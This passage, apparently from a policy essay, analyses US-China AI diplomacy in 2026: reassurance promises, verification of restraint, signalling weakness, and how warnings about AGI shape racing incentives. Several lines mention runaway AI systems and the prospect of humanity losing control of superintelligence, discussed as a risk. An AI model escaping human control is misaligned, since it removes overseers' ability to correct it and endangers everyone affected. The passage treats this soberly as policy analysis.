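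According to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on the day of that interview, then added that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd also notes that Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. People could remain in charge of such a command, but a Chinese general would want to know how they would do so.

None of these agreements includes a promise that China will be safe if the United States pulls far ahead. The incident channel could stop Beijing from mistaking a runaway AI system for an American cyberattack, but it gives Chinese leaders no assurance about their position in ten years.

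At both summits, the reassurance Xi asked for most plainly was about Taiwan. In September he wanted Washington to keep opposing Taiwan's independence, and in Shenzhen he told Trump to keep "doing the right thing" to avoid a serious setback, according to Xinhua's account. In both accounts he raised Taiwan and AI separately. If Beijing sees them as separate problems, promises about AI will do less to keep the peace in the Taiwan Strait than promises about Taiwan.

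### Whether a promise could bind a later president

A US president could promise not to use a superintelligence to dominate China, but could not stop a successor from doing so. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides might gain from the promise, but the stronger side will be free to break it later, and the weaker side knows this in advance.

Trump's own reassurance to Xi in Shenzhen was limited to their time in office. He told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and his term ends in January 2029. Xi welcomed him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. If Xi judges rivals by personal impressions, as Yarhi-Milo found that Western leaders did, the friendship may reassure him about Trump, but it is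 not evidence of how the next president will act.

China's safety doesn't depend entirely on American promises, since its nuclear weapons would probably still deter the United States. IAPS also thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to become superintelligent. If Mazarr is right that AI will advance in many small steps, Beijing can watch what Washington does with each new capability and adjust. Beijing would find the United States easier to trust if it had used earlier capabilities without threatening China.

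Gradual progress in AI would also give Washington a reason to keep its promise, since it would lose Chinese cooperation later if it broke its word early. A sudden jump in capability would remove that reason. Beijing would then be relying on its nuclear weapons, and the promise would add very little to its security.

But the promise can be useful even if Chinese leaders doubt it. In the example where an attack is worth −40, they attack when they put the chance of domination at 45%. A promise that lowered their estimate to 35% would dissuade them, even though they would still think there was a good chance the Americans would break it.

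### Whether Beijing could check

AI systems are hard to count, and restraint in developing or using them is even harder to verify. Inspectors could confirm that a missile silo was empty, but they couldn't confirm that nobody was training a dangerous model somewhere. The promises made so far are also hard to verify. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't defined a major military action or said how much a human has to do. Even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is formally involved in the decision.

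Governments could start with promises about acts the other side would notice. If the United States promised not to sabotage Chinese data centres, Beijing would have some chance of detecting a violation, though it might struggle to tell sabotage from an accident. A published change in the chip rules is easier to check, because Chinese companies would find out within weeks whether they could buy the chips. It is also a better signal than a speech, because American companies or officials would lose something by it.

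Rideout avoids most of this problem, since resilience protects a country whether or not its rival keeps its word. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology suggest starting modestly, with "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Regular talks can't verify a secret programme, but they could help officials judge whether an unexplained failure was an attack, provided that someone answers when the channel is used.

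### Whether soft words would look weak

Some people in China did take an American offer to talk as a sign of weakness. Before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission raises a more serious version of the objection. The commission found in its 2026 report that the year's summits had not reduced Chinese efforts to weaken the United States, including cyber operations against American infrastructure, and that Chinese military operations around Taiwan had grown.

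The Commission's findings are decent evidence that warm words alone don't produce restraint. They are weaker evidence that warm words encourage aggression, because most of those activities began long before the summits and might have grown anyway. The findings also concern general friendliness. Washington hadn't offered Beijing the specific promise that Schelling's argument requires.

Looking weak would also reduce one danger but might increase another. Chinese leaders who thought they were winning in AI would have less reason to attack out of fear that their chance was running out. But they might become bolder over Taiwan, as Khrushchev did in Cuba after he decided that Kennedy would not resist. Glaser and her co-authors avoid this problem by combining the promise with stronger defences. If Washington dropped the word "dominance" in the same month that it delivered anti-ship missiles to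 Taipei, however, Beijing would probably pay more attention to the missiles.

The week of the Shenzhen summit shows that Washington can be firm with Beijing and still hold talks. Washington signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners and tightened its chip rules, and Xi still met Trump three days later. But Beijing takes firmness about chips as an effort to hold China back, as its earlier rebuff to Amodei showed. Firmness about defending Taiwan would fit the promise better, because China could avoid its effects by not attacking.

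### Whether honest warnings make things worse

Reassurance works best if Chinese leaders don't expect AI to decide who rules the world. People who believe it might do so face the choice Clark described: they can try to convince governments, which could make an attack more likely, or they can mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

Keeping quiet about advanced AI is hardly possible, because the companies are selling the technology and China can test it. If China's leaders first learned about AGI from a working American system, they would have less time to think than if they had heard warnings years earlier, and they might panic. Silence would also leave officials unprepared for accidents, misuse and loss of control.

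The content of the warning matters more. A warning that AGI will give its owner a decisive advantage makes winning look more attractive, while a warning that its owner may lose control of it makes racing look more dangerous for everyone. In the earlier example based on RAND's model, both countries raced because accelerating against a cautious rival added 3.5 to the expected prize, more than the shared danger of 3. If both governments came to rate the shared danger at 5, each would again do better by going slowly, as long as it put the chance of the other racing below 30%.

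A frightening account of losing control of AI gives both governments a reason to slow down, but each still needs some grounds for thinking the other will do the same, and reassurance can help provide them.

The same people often give both warnings. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November 2026. VOA reports that he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a system a thousand times smarter than people. An official in Beijing could take the essay as a reason to cooperate, but one who read only the title and remembered Wang telling Congress that the United States was being outspent might take it as a reason to develop AI faster.
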